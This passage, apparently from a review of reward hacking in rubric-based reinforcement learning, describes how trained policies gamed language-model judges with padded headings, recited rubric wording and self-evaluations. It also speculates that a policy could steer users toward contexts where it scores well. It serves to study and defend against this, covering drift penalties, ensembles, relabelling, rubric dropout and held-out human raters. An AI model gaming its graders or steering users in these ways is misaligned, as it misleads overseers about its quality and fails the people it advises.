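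Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded their policy every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. On a medical test, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On a science test, the stronger judge's score fell more than 20 points from its peak. Late in training, the replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

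In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met by the policy, and measured how much of this new credit three stronger models all rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

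A stronger judge helped a great deal but didn't solve the problem, because the policy could also exploit the checklist. In the medical run with the stronger judge, models that graded with the checklist preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models compared the replies without the checklist, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's replies were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

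Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline came from what their checklists rewarded. About 90% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and less than 9% depended on the reply being correct or leaving something out. Listing what good advice should mention is easier than listing every way it can go wrong. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting. All the judges were language models, so human raters might have found a smaller decline.

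### Reciting a value without acting on it

The invented card for C (help the child take responsibility) has the same imbalance. Its attentional policies reward decisions the boy could make, consequences at school, goals he could set and jobs the parent could hand over. None penalises a lecture, a false claim or a reply three times longer than the parent needs.

A policy trained on this card might write: "Invite him to take ownership of his learning journey. Let him make meaningful choices, set goals that matter to him and experience the natural results of his decisions." This touches almost everything on the card but doesn't help the parent decide what to do at six o'clock. A careless judge could pass it by making the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found most often. The judge might give credit for a two-part criterion when the reply meets only one part, such as setting a goal but never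 checking it. It might also infer a specific choice from the phrase "meaningful choices", or accept anything about responsibility in general.

Nobody has trained a policy on values cards and looked for this, but similar things have happened elsewhere. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, without making the system more precise at finding defects. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words during training, while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite 2025 research in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

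### Do contexts limit over-optimisation?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a moral graph should be less vulnerable to over-optimisation. Each value applies only in its own context, and contexts change several times in a conversation, so a policy is less likely to over-optimise any one value. They add that the values on cards are closer to what people care about than goals or preferences are. They concede that over-optimisation could still occur within a context, and they did not train a model to test the argument.

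The argument is reasonable for one kind of failure. A policy rewarded for curiosity in every conversation might try to inspire a user who is panicking, and a separate value for users in distress would discourage that. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the exploitation to generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts, because a policy can then use one trick to earn a reward on all of them. This gives the argument some indirect support.

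But the checklists in both 2026 studies were specific to each prompt, and the policies still exploited them. These checklists are a fairly close comparison because the context in the moral graph study was just the prompt. A context limits where a value applies, but the same judge or reward model scores the responses in every context. If it rewards repeating a card's wording, the policy can learn to repeat whichever card applies.

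Matching contexts at every turn might also lead a policy trained on whole conversations to steer users towards contexts in which it scores well, for instance by treating a practical question as a sign of distress. This is speculative, but a developer could check whether the mix of matched contexts changes during training.

A developer could test the main claim by training two policies, one with cards matched to each context and one with the same set of cards for every prompt. People would then compare the two policies' replies at several levels of drift.

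### Does pooling make a reward easier to exploit?

Gârbacea makes an almost opposite argument about shared rewards, as part of her case for personal models. She says averaging inconsistent judgements produces spurious patterns in the scores, which a policy then learns to exploit. She adds that a pooled model can't distinguish a reply that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides people, so its reward signal is ambiguous. She supports this with citations and reports no experiment.

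She cites a study by Gao and colleagues, which shows that policies exploit reward models but doesn't examine pooling. All the labels came from one gold model and always favoured the reply it scored higher, so over-optimisation happened without any disagreement between raters. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels and found nearly the same relationship between data and peak gain. This doesn't settle the question of pooling, because random noise around one standard is very different from two groups of parents with different values.

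Splitting the data also leaves each personal model with less to learn from. If 500 people share 32,000 judgements, each model has 64, far fewer than the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. Sharing components between people would reduce the problem, but a separate model for each person could easily be more exploitable than a single model for everyone.

A fair test would keep the number of labels the same, train a pooled reward model and one for each group, optimise a policy against each, and have new raters from every group judge the results. Until someone does this, neither argument is a good reason to expect protection from over-optimisation.

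### Defences and their limits

The drift penalty is the standard defence. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At the same amount of drift, policies trained with a penalty got higher scores from the learned reward model but no better scores from the gold model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Drift is also a poor measure of harm, because a small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour a lot. Between steps 15 and 45 of the legal model's training, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged drift stayed below 0.01. A developer should therefore choose $\beta$ by checking the quality of the replies.

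Averaging the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, reduces the errors that the models don't share. Suppose that four models each have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the reply with the highest average score out of 16 has an expected quality of 1.58 and an expected error of 0.39. With one model, both are 1.25. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the expected quality is 1.39 and the expected error is 0.87. Models trained on the same labels will probably share many errors, so it makes sense to start them from different base models. Even then, all of them could learn to reward recitals if the labels favored them. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite.

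Collecting new labels on the policy's own replies addresses the cause more directly. In the three-reply example, a rater who judged 1,000 replies would see about 20 recitals from the starting model and about 220 after training with $\beta = 0.05$, so the reward model could learn that recitals are bad. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta' d \ln k$ to the gold score if the constants stayed the same between rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later research finding that repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time. The new labels should come from people or a different judge, because the original judge would probably approve the recitals again.

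Yang and colleagues removed a random part of the checklist's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. Removing about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Scores still fell after their peak, but less steeply.

Near-duplicates weaken this defence. If three attentional policies all reward mentioning choices, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes that reward only one time in eight. Dropping them as a group removes it half the time, and group dropping did better in Yang and colleagues' experiments. For values cards, a developer could group similar attentional policies across the whole consideration set. Dropping too many criteria can also hurt performance, as the medical policy did slightly worse with about 60% of them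 missing than with no dropout.

All these methods need an independent check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements from people whose labels were not used in training. These raters should judge how well a reply carries out the considerations and whether it is good advice overall. If the first score rises while the second falls, the policy may be exploiting the cards. The raters might also simply dislike the values the crowd chose, so the developer should ask for their reasons here too.

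These judgements can also show when to stop training. With 400 yes-or-no judgements at each checkpoint, the margin of error is about five points, so a decline as small as the one in Yang and colleagues' medical run could go unnoticed. Using the same prompts each time makes small changes easier to detect.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write replies with the checklist in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same replies would be without the checklist. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. In the runs with the weaker training judge, that judge's score never indicated a useful stopping point. A developer could use the gap to decide when to pay for human judgements, and keep the earlier checkpoints in case raters prefer one of them.
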